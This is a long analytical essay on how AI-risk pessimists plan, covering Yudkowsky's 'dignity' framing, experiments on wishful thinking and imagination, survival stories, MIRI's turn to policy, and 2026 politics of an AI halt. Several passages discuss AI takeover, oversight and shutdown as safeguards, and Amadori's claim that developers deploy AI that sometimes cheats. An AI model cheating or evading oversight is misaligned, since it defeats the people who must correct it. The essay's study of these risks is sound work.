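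Accidents in other fields suggest that surprises tend to make things worse. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers were capable scientists, but they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about rockets. When engineers have misunderstood something fundamental, the rocket generally explodes early rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

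People remember these examples because they went badly, so the examples don't show how often a first attempt succeeds. Yudkowsky nonetheless continued the theme in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins with Viking 1, a lander whose battery started to degrade after six years on Mars, where no technician could repair it.

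In the 2021 discussion, Steve Omohundro defended a scheme that Yudkowsky thought hopeless. Omohundro proposed that people should run AI systems only with mathematical proof that their behaviour would stay within safe limits, and should eventually require hardware that checks the proof before running a system. He saw no fundamental obstacle, and noted that one early AI system could already prove 56% of the theorems in a formal library of mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that a proof about the arithmetic inside a neural network does not show what the system is trying to do in the outside world. He thought the plan would need a complete change in how people build AI and would still be far from safe.

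Omohundro expected such a change. He considered current methods wasteful and temporary, for reasons that had nothing to do with needing his plan to work. He may have been wrong, but he wasn't adopting a comfortable improbability. An outsider can't tell from the plan alone whether its assumptions were chosen to make it work, and would have to ask the planner how they came to believe them.

### What a desperate scheme costs

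Yudkowsky's argument that such schemes do harm is mainly about the people who invent them. Planners find out that a plan is bad by taking objections seriously. Someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" no longer does this, so the plans they go on to carry out will be worse than average. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular plan is harmful, since the plan may be a harmless piece of mathematics.

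In 2021, a guest asked Yudkowsky about stirring up public fear of AI research. He compared the idea to arguing that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done. He worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason to build powerful AI before anyone else. Another guest pointed out that a lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public's reaction to genetics had blocked the good uses along with the bad and had driven the science into other countries. Both were describing real effects, so a campaign can slow a technology and still fail to produce the result its organisers wanted.

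One of Ladish's commenters made the argument more precise. It is much easier to think of a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan has to produce many good planners for each reckless one to do more good than harm. If a reckless plan did twenty times as much harm as a good plan did good, one reckless planner in every 21 would cancel out the other twenty. Ladish accepted the concern, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, which isn't very reassuring because the cult did kill people.

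### A sober phrase or a hopeful one

If the danger lies in people's habits of thought, the way they talk to themselves may matter. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's post, describes three ways to keep working when nothing you can do makes survival likely. You can change your psychology, which is hard, change your beliefs and come to hope that something will work, or change your goal, as Yudkowsky did by aiming at dignity. The summary favours changing your goal because beliefs are connected, so people who force themselves to believe that survival is likely will make worse predictions about AI, and then worse decisions.

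This is a fair objection to forced hope, but not to acceptance in Bratman's sense, which doesn't change what a person believes. It is less clear that people can accept an assumption for years without coming to believe it.

Some of Ladish's commenters wanted to use both phrases. One thought "dying with dignity" was better for getting people to face the facts, so that they would be less tempted to deceive themselves or quietly adopt optimistic assumptions. After that, the commenter thought, "playing to your outs" would probably help them do better work from day to day. This commenter had gone through something like mourning in October 2017 and considered it important, but did not want to work in that mood every hour.

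Another commenter strongly preferred the sober phrase because they believed people would take "playing to your outs" as permission to assume comforting but unlikely things, however carefully someone explained the difference. They also expected people who had already come to terms with the danger to stay calmer if a chance appeared at the last moment. A third said the hopeful phrase gave them the illusion of a strategy without directing their attention anywhere useful.

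People misread the sober phrase too. TIME (2023) reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" in the post, although he had written there that giving up would not improve the log odds. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up interview for the Bankless podcast, the host Ryan Sean Adams quoted a line he attributed to a MIRI director, "We've given up hope, but not the fight", and asked how this was possible. The word "dignity" leads some people to resign themselves, and "outs" could encourage wishful planning. Using the sober phrase first and the hopeful one afterwards seems the most sensible suggestion, although it rests on one person's account of their own mind.

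Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. Askwho Casts AI, which publishes audio readings of articles, lists its main headings, including advice not to make the end of the world about oneself and to simply decide to be sane. According to the accompanying summary, he regards this kind of resilience as "a skill issue", which suggests that he no longer expects a slogan to be enough.

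### Yudkowsky's own unlikely assumption

Since 2022 Yudkowsky has put his hopes in delaying AGI, which he once thought almost useless. In the 2021 discussion he said that the main difficulty was technical, and that even several major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI within a couple of years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it. When a guest raised the possibility of delay, he asked what the delay would be for if everybody died at the end.

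In 2023 he called for a moratorium on large AI training runs. He told an interviewer that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he would call his book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. Anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. In April 2026 he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. According to Askwho Casts AI's summary, he argues for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that runs the most advanced AI, because closing one company or one country's data centre would not change the overall course.

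He became more interested in a halt after hearing evidence about public opinion, which is some evidence against the charge that he too is assuming something improbable because it is comfortable. He also thinks humanity can't survive without a treaty, so on his view he loses nothing by planning only for worlds that have one.

That defence depends on his reasons for ruling out everything else. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the 2025 book, lists among the book's explicit premises that all existing plans to prevent extinction are "clearly doomed". The reviewer agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years. The Decoder's reporter understood Yudkowsky to regard research on the inner workings of AI models, and tests of what they can do, as meaningless without a total ban. But suppose there is a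 10% chance of a world without a treaty in which alignment research could raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. That research would add 0.5 points overall, as much as the duller plan in the earlier example. If Yudkowsky is wrong that a treaty is the only way to survive, he is ignoring a winnable world, as the reader with the clever scheme did.

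## Do people really slide from "we need this to be true" to "this is probably true"?

Yudkowsky based his claim that people stack up convenient assumptions on his impression of the people he had argued with. A planner can take something for granted without thinking it likely, as Bratman's construction planner does by budgeting for the highest price in every range. But people may lose track of the difference and come to think an assumption is likely when they adopted it only because a plan needed it. A few informal trials with a puzzle game suggest that this happens easily. Psychologists have also spent decades studying whether people come to believe what they imagine and whether they come to believe what they want to be true.

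### Nine wrong forecasts

A LessWrong writer who uses the name Raemon ran the trials. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), he describes testing a planning workshop with Baba Is You, a video game in which the player pushes blocks around a small map and some of the blocks are words that set the rules. People normally solve a level by experimenting. Raemon instead asked his participants to look at the screen without moving, write down a complete plan, and give each step a probability. In *Exercise*, his instructions for the task, he also tells players to think of ways each step might surprise them, and to change the plan if a surprise seems more likely than what they had expected.

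Three junior alignment researchers each did this alone with him. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels before reaching a harder one. The third had played a little before. At the hard level, each said that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each then gave that assumption a probability of about 70% and carried out a plan based on it, which failed. Each came up with another assumption they wouldn't normally have thought likely, gave it 70% as well, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time. Only one lowered his estimate, to 60%.

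A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If these forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, each plan would have had a 30% chance of failing, and the chance of all nine failing would have been 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. Using a 40% chance of failure for the plan forecast at 60% raises this only to 2.6 in 100,000, so bad luck is not a believable explanation.

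We can infer much less from the failures about what the right estimate would have been. Nine guesses with a 25% chance each would all fail 7.5% of the time, and nine with a 10% chance each would all fail 39% of the time. The researchers may have made guesses that were worth trying but unlikely to be right, and overestimated their chances.

### What three people can show

The trials involved only three people and had no control group that judged the same assumptions without needing them for a plan. So we can't tell whether needing an assumption raised the researchers' estimates or whether they would have been just as overconfident about any guess in an unfamiliar game.

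The nine forecasts were probably not independent either, since someone who misunderstands one rule can fail three times for the same reason. At the extreme, if each person's three forecasts always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be three tests, and the chance that well-calibrated people fail them all would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. That is still low, but someone who runs many exercises and writes about the striking ones will sometimes see a result like it.

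The game's levels also mislead players on purpose. Raemon acknowledges this but thinks real research is mostly harder, because a puzzle has a guaranteed solution, a small set of rules and clear feedback at the end. After a commenter asked, he also remembered that the newcomers had solved their first levels by the same method of planning in advance. He had left these successes out of the original post and accepted that they weakened its rhetorical force.

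His girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people, who were also very confident in plans that then failed. Later he repeated it with a mixture of newer and more experienced people in AI safety, several of them fairly pessimistic. One solved the level on the first try. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance, failed all three, and was surprised by the mistakes every time. A calibrated person would fail three such attempts in a row one time in eight, so this is not a sign of serious bias.

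Raemon thought this group did better overall, though he published no scores. Its members differed from the first three in both experience and outlook, so either could explain the better result.

### A puzzle always has an answer

A commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty. Someone playing a puzzle game knows that the level can be solved, so if they have checked everything else, needing an assumption to solve it is real evidence that the assumption is true.

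Suppose a player thinks there is a 5% chance that a guess about the rules is right and makes the level solvable, and a 15% chance that something they have overlooked provides another solution. The remaining 80% is the chance that the level is impossible. Since the designer has made sure that it is possible, the player should discard the 80% and raise the guess from 5% to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. To justify 70%, the guess would have to be more than twice as likely as everything overlooked. The researchers were therefore right to raise their estimates but raised them much too far. Another commenter, who had played the game a lot, said that guesses made in such desperation worked less than one time in ten.

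Nobody has guaranteed that humanity's problem with AI has a solution, so in the same calculation the 80% stays and the guess keeps its 5%. A pessimist who reasoned like the puzzle players would make the extra mistake of treating the need for a solution as a sign that one exists. The trials cannot show whether people make this mistake, because that reasoning is correct in the game.

Other readers disagreed about the lesson for AI. One argued that if abstract reasoning about unfamiliar things is unreliable, people should also distrust the arguments for doom. Another answered that the players had erred in one direction, by being too confident in whatever their plan required. A third compared alignment to designing a code that nobody can break. If ten parts all have to work and each has a 30% chance of failing, the whole design works only 2.8% of the time, so uncertainty should make people less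 confident that it will work. This reply is sound if survival requires all ten parts and no failure can be repaired, but much of the disagreement between pessimists and their critics is about whether those conditions hold.

### Assuming something makes it look likelier

Controlled experiments give better evidence on what happens when people reason as though something were true. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. He argued that people do the task by temporarily assuming the hypothesis and checking how well it accounts for the evidence, and that while doing so they see the problem differently, look for different information, and neglect the alternatives. On his account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true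 is enough to raise their confidence in it.

This is a problem for the distinction between acceptance and belief. A pessimist who chooses projects on the assumption that catastrophe can still be avoided is doing what Koehler describes, but for years rather than minutes.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early demonstration in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later, say, commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards thought it more likely. In another study the paper cites, people who had explained an invented theory remained more confident in it a week later.

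In their own first experiment, they analysed the answers of 307 students. Each student read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw four answers each man had given on a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious actions. Both men had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no connection. A control group did arithmetic instead. All the students then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship, and estimated the correlation.

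| What the students explained | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Risk-takers do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| No relationship | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two of the three, one after the other | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining why risk-takers might do better, or why they might do worse, moved the average rating about two points in the direction explained. Explaining why there might be no connection left it at about the control group's level. Explaining a second possibility brought the ratings back to about that level, even when it was not the opposite of the first. The students who had explained only one possibility were no less sure of their answers than the others, so they felt no extra doubt that might have warned them the task had influenced them. They also mentioned fewer alternatives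 when they gave their reasons.

None of the students had any reason to want risk-takers to make good or bad firefighters, so the slide can start without any wish for comfort. A researcher who carefully works out how alignment might prove easy is doing what the students did, and may come to think it more likely, even if they began as a sceptic. Someone who spends every day explaining how AI will kill everyone may likewise come to think that more likely. But the students knew little about the question and were given evidence that was balanced on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how far the estimates of an expert with years of evidence would move.

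The planning fallacy probably has a similar source. This is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than it does, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. People picture the steps they will take to finish the work, and a clear picture of success makes them overlook many of the ways it could be delayed. The fallacy supports Yudkowsky's advice to be suspicious of detailed schemes. But it concerns projects that people believe they can complete, so it is only indirect evidence about plans that need an unlikely assumption.

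### Wanting something is different

Most people would explain this slide as wishful thinking, but the evidence for that is surprisingly mixed. Football fans usually expect their own team to win, but they may support the team because it is good. To test whether wanting a result makes people expect it, experimenters have to decide at random which result each person will want.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing a particular colour. In four experiments, people gave no higher probabilities when the colour would win them something than when it would lose them something.

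Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed 17 reports of experiments that varied what people wanted. In games of chance, wanting a result more than doubled the odds that people would predict it (12 samples, 841 people), but on average it made no difference to how likely they said the result was (9 samples, 286 people). For contests and similar events, it shifted people's judgments by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. That average covers only five experiments and omits two that found no effect but didn't report enough detail, so the true figure is probably lower.

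One weakness of the card and bead experiments is that people could see the chances, so a player who knew that half the cards were marked would say 50% whatever they hoped for. Park, Windschitl and colleagues avoided this in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* by showing 269 students the end of a real college basketball game. A coin toss gave each student a team, and the student would get a chocolate bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when one team was a point behind and had the ball. Of the students asked which team would win, 75.4% chose their own, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

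Asking for a prediction and asking for a probability are logically the same question, but Park and colleagues argue that people take the first as leaving room for a hunch, while the second makes them think about the evidence. Someone who says alignment will be easy may therefore be expressing a hope, and may give a fairly sober probability if asked for one.

Raemon's researchers gave probabilities, which are the judgments that wishes seem to affect least. Koehler's explanation fits their behaviour better than wishful thinking does, because they had just worked out how the level could be solved if the assumption held. But wishful thinking could be worse in a plan for surviving AI than in predictions about a basketball game. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that desires have less influence when people know they will soon find out whether they were right, and nobody may be able to check an assumption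 about superhuman AI until it is too late. Quick feedback does not reliably correct the error, though, since Raemon's researchers found out within minutes that they were wrong and went on giving about 70%.

Newer work has not settled the question. In one experiment, people who were promised money if a randomly chosen team won its next game thought that team likelier to win than did people whose money depended on its opponent. This may not have been wishful thinking, because drawing people's attention to a team, without any money, had a similar effect. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (2010), Vosgerau argued that people mistake their excitement about high stakes for a sign that the outcome is likely, which could make them too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. De Molière and Harris could not reproduce such results in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

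Two recent findings support the idea more. Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, paid people to identify patterns on a screen, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to recognise the threatening patterns, as though they were avoiding bad news. This is closer to the position of the pessimist, who is also trying to judge something frightening from unclear evidence, than a study involving a chocolate bar is. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) reported that people shift their beliefs towards what they want when evidence makes them feel better or worse than they had expected. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed the first three of Melnikoff and Strohminger's five experiments, including participants originally excluded for failing attention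 checks, and the results held. They could not check the fourth because the data were not available.

### Do honest odds make people give up?

If people did drift towards optimism, letting them might still be worthwhile, because an accurate estimate could destroy their will to work. Ladish's evidence for this was one discouraged researcher he had heard from. The third participant in Raemon's later group was also discouraged. They began by believing in the skill of thinking ahead, and came away shaken and unsure whether they believed in long-term planning at all. But their discouragement came from their own mistakes, which a different slogan would not have hidden.

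*(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) tested whether people are right to value optimism. Participants recommended optimism more to people carrying out a decision than to people still making one. When experimenters made people more optimistic about a task, those people kept at it longer, but their results did not improve as much as others had expected. In another experiment, participants predicting how well a person would perform weighed most clues accurately but gave optimism far too much weight. A writer for *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, adds that these studies don't rule out optimism as a good general approach to life.

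The extra persistence matters more in AI safety than in a short laboratory task, because research can take years and someone who gives up in the first year will produce nothing. But persistence helps only if the plan is good. In the earlier example, a scheme that relied on three assumptions added 0.27 percentage points to the chance of survival, while a duller plan that didn't need them added 0.5. If results rise in proportion to effort, someone who sees the odds clearly and chooses the duller plan would have to lose more than 46% of their energy for the self-deceived planner to do better. The comparison changes if accurate odds drive people out of the field altogether, and Ladish's single report isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

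### How far the fear is justified

The best-supported part of this slide is the step from treating something as true to finding it more believable. A pessimist who works for a long time on one route to survival should expect to become more confident in that route for reasons unconnected with evidence. There is weaker support for the part Yudkowsky emphasised, in which people come to believe the assumption because they need comfort. Needing an assumption also differs slightly from imagining or wanting it, and the experiments on imagining and wanting were not designed to isolate the effect of needing.

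Testing this directly wouldn't be difficult. Experimenters could give two groups the same puzzles and ask how likely a particular guess about the rules is to be true. One group would see no way to solve the puzzle without the guess, while the other would have an alternative. Some of the puzzles should be impossible, as one of Raemon's commenters proposed, so that players couldn't assume a solution existed. If the first group still gave higher estimates than the second on the impossible puzzles, needing the guess to be true would be making it seem more likely. The cases of Raemon's three researchers suggest that the difference could be large, but without a second group for comparison, they can't show that it exists.

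## How do pessimists work out what their outs are, and which have they chosen?

Planners have no list of humanity's outs, but they can look for them by supposing that people are alive and free a long time from now and asking what must have happened. Each answer describes a kind of out. Three philosophers have done this in detail, and pessimists have staked money and careers on a few of the answers.

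### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with an argument for doom whose premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and each can be false in two ways, which gives four survival stories.

| Story | What happens | Main obstacle | What it asks of people now |
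|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau** | The science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI keeps improving and may soon help to improve itself | Very little |
| **Cultural plateau** | Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful | Developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone | Turn accidents into support for a ban |
| **Alignment** | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems as partners |
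| **Oversight** | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up | Better tools for monitoring and shutting down AI |

If a technical plateau keeps AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, we survive whatever anyone does, so that possibility doesn't help in choosing between plans. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will plateau in this way. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. Even without superhuman systems, millions of human-level ones in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be enough to destroy humanity. Critics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may hold AI back for decades, but that survival, as they define it, has to last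 a few thousand years.

A ban would have to last as long, which makes it harder than the halt most campaigners have in mind. A ban only on systems stronger than today's would have an unclear boundary. Banning machine learning altogether, or even programming languages, would be clearer but far more drastic. Controlling the specialised chips that large AI models need looks more practical, because the chips are scarce and very hard to make.

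Governments would also have to agree that the danger is real. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer, "Right now, we don't have an emergency" (quoted by Cappelen and colleagues). Even if governments agreed, AI would be hard to stop because it is profitable, and it becomes harder to stop as people depend on it more. Each developer keeps the rewards of going ahead but shares the risk with everyone else, so they could all think the race too dangerous and still continue.

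The alignment story requires less than people often assume, because humanity would survive if the systems' goals had nothing to do with us, for example if they pursued only abstract mathematics. The philosophers still think this unlikely, though many researchers are more hopeful. Companies are building AI to work for competing firms, so its goals will conflict with some people's. Almost any goal also takes resources, and people will try to keep control of the systems. If a company did build an indifferent AI that left for space, its researchers would then build a more useful one.

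Oversight is less likely to keep working the longer it is needed, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. If the yearly chance of a fatal failure were 0.1%, humanity would have a 95% chance of lasting fifty years but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. Part of the philosophers' pessimism about oversight therefore comes from the long period they chose. Somebody who mainly fears the next ten years has less reason to dismiss oversight.

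The four stories cover nearly every case because Cappelen and colleagues fit odd ones into them. They count rival AI systems that hold one another in check as a kind of oversight, and people who merge with AI as a kind of alignment. But the exercise finds kinds of outs rather than particular events. A planner can learn from it that a ban would save humanity, but not how to get one, so Collman's warning about unnoticed outs still applies within each story.

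### Multiplying the chances

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice has holes, and AI destroys humanity only if it gets through all four. The catastrophe probability is therefore the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. One of their imaginary forecasters, who puts most hope in a ban, gives the stories chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The calculation is

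0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.4788

so this person's catastrophe probability is about 48%. The last column below works out what would happen if someone could raise one of the chances by ten percentage points.

| Story | Chance of success if the earlier stories fail | Chance that humanity is still in danger afterwards | Catastrophe probability if this chance were ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
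| Technical plateau | 5% | 95% | 42.8% |
| Cultural plateau | 30% | 66.5% | 41.0% |
| Alignment | 20% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| Oversight | 10% | 47.9% | 42.6% |

The scheme in the earlier example needed three conditions at once, so the least likely condition was the best one to work on. Here any one story is enough, so the same ten points help most in the story that is already most likely. The differences in the last column are small, though, so how easily someone can raise each chance will usually matter more than how high it starts.

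The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each story. A forecaster who gives every story 10% gets a catastrophe probability of about 66%, one who gives every story 50% gets 6.25%, and one who gives every story 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues make two errors here. They write that the last forecaster thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the first does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of catastrophe. Their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three. They also write that giving every story a chance between 5% and 25% yields a catastrophe probability between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

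Neither slip affects their main conclusion, which is that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable guesses. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful still needs a 75% chance of success from alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%. That argument is effective against optimists, but it helps pessimists less because its figures are illustrations, not measurements. It is also easy to forget that the 20% for alignment has to be the chance of success in a world where people have already failed to agree on a ban and are probably still racing.

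### Three filters for a plan

Alex Amadori starts from that race in *The Three Filters* (2026). He works for ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on AI development. In his view, whoever first built and controlled a superintelligence could take over every other country with little loss. So everyone would have to build it first or stop the others, and each developer would have a reason to skip one more precaution. He argues that a plan for survival has to get past three dangers.

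- **War between nuclear powers.** A state that is losing the race may see defeat as equivalent to having its cities vaporised. It could attack its rival's electricity grid, back a coup or invade, and he sees nothing that would reliably stop the fighting from becoming nuclear.
- **Misaligned AI.** Under pressure, developers make a system only as safe as it has to be for people to use it. Software engineers will work with an AI that sometimes cheats if they usually catch it. When such a system takes over AI research, nobody will have tested it on work of that kind.
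- **A permanent dictatorship.** If somebody does learn to control a superintelligence, a government or a clever rival will probably seize the project. Whoever ends up in charge could rule the whole world and never lose power.

Alignment research deals with the second danger at most. Helping a responsible company win the race fails on all three, because the race itself may start a war, punish caution and attract people who want the prize for themselves. Amadori thinks only two things together would be enough: governments coordinating well enough to stop or slow the work, and the public understanding the danger well enough to judge whether the work should continue.

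The filters change the Swiss cheese calculation, since avoiding destruction by AI isn't worth much if war or dictatorship follows. In the example above, the forecaster's chance of survival is 52.1%, of which alignment and oversight provide 18.6 points. If war or dictatorship ruined half of the cases where alignment or oversight prevented destruction, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 42.8%, and a ban would provide two-thirds of it instead of just over half.

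Two of his claims need more support than he gives them. He says all alignment work makes AI more capable, because engineers can measure capability more easily than safety. His main example is the training method behind ChatGPT, in which people rate answers and developers adjust the model towards the highest-rated ones. That is one case, and he offers no measurements. He is also very confident that a losing superpower would commit open acts of war, a prediction nobody can test in advance.

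He isn't quite as strict with his own plan as with the others. He asks whether alignment research would succeed during a race, but he assumes international coordination would end the race, which is the hardest part of achieving coordination. A country that suspected its rival of breaking an agreement would have the same motive to attack as one that was losing. A halt gets past the first filter only if each side can check on the other, as Amadori recognises when he calls for mutual monitoring.

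### How MIRI moved from research to politics

MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation changing its work because its out changed. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up AI's arrival, because he thought a more intelligent system would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided he was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an ambitious new line of research. Soares reported in December 2020 that the effort had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

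In 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication, for reasons it explained in a 2024 strategy update. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. The public had also taken warnings more seriously than the leaders had thought possible. Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a moratorium was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The majority leader asked guests at a US Senate forum for their P(doom).

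In the update, MIRI wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it thought everything else it knew of was even less likely to succeed. A card player playing to their outs reasons the same way. Later that year, in its communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough.

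One member of MIRI's staff disagreed, writing in the update that they expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. A reader objected that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research. MIRI's comparison of long shots omits this kind of effect, in which one bet changes other people's outs.

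Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest public version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is any superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. They say the situation isn't hopeless, because no such system exists yet and people can still prevent it. Since their claim is about present methods, the halt they want need not be permanent. MIRI has asked for one that lasts until people understand the problem far better.

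For a halt to save humanity, the relevant governments must fear AI enough to give up its benefits, agree on terms, be able to catch anyone who cheats, and maintain the halt until somebody solves alignment. MIRI's staff have tried to make the middle steps more concrete. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI until it can be developed without that danger. Its main tools, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, are restrictions on certain research and limits on the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model.

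In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same idea, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor development and enforce the bans. He modelled the proposal on arms control agreements, and admitted that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. In late 2025 the team was only beginning to work out which laws could require chip monitoring and what tamper-proof equipment for it would look like.

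By then MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year and had roughly seven people working on communications. MIRI (2025) reported that its talks with policymakers had become more productive and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but said it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action. These are MIRI's own impressions, from a fundraising post. In 2026 MIRI expanded its public work, and *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for news and analysis about AI.

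MIRI's leaders don't publish a probability for a halt, but a figure from Soares implies that he puts the chance of a successful one below 50%. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), he said in an interview published on 21 October that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade is above 50%. A successful halt would prevent this. He also said that extinction is not inevitable, and that he had not paid into his pension for ten years. Not saving is consistent with his work, because he saves according to what he thinks will probably happen and chooses his work for the worlds where it could make a difference.

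### What 2026 has done for a halt

Opinion has moved since Amodei's remark in 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who wanted the option of a slowdown signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed it in its August newsletter. On 12 September Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's report on the reactions (2026), he proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to ETV Bharat (2026), implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

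These proposals are much weaker than what MIRI asks for. The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down, and evaluators can work inside a company that is developing AI at full speed. Slowing the race gives researchers more time, which helps if alignment is merely difficult. If MIRI is right that only a shutdown will do, slowing down postpones the catastrophe but leaves its probability about the same. Cappelen and colleagues note that even if every survival story is going to fail, people should want the catastrophe to happen later.

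Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders also called for action. To become law, Ansari's demand would still need a majority in Congress and a president willing to sign it.

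Donald Trump is not willing to slow AI at the moment. He said on 26 September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. That day he and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

Trump has been more open to talking with China. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. On 13 October, MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international AI governance. Agreeing to talk is easy, but a halt would need a channel like this, and the two governments did not have one a year earlier.

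Of the things a halt requires, fear of AI has grown most. The two powers have begun to talk, but Washington's willingness to give up AI's benefits has hardly changed. A halt needs all of these at once, so the year's events give people who already favoured a halt good reason to be more hopeful, but don't make it likely.

People who accept much of the danger also doubt that a complete shutdown is feasible. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that we should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to stop later when it matters most, but that simply shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

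### Making people more intelligent

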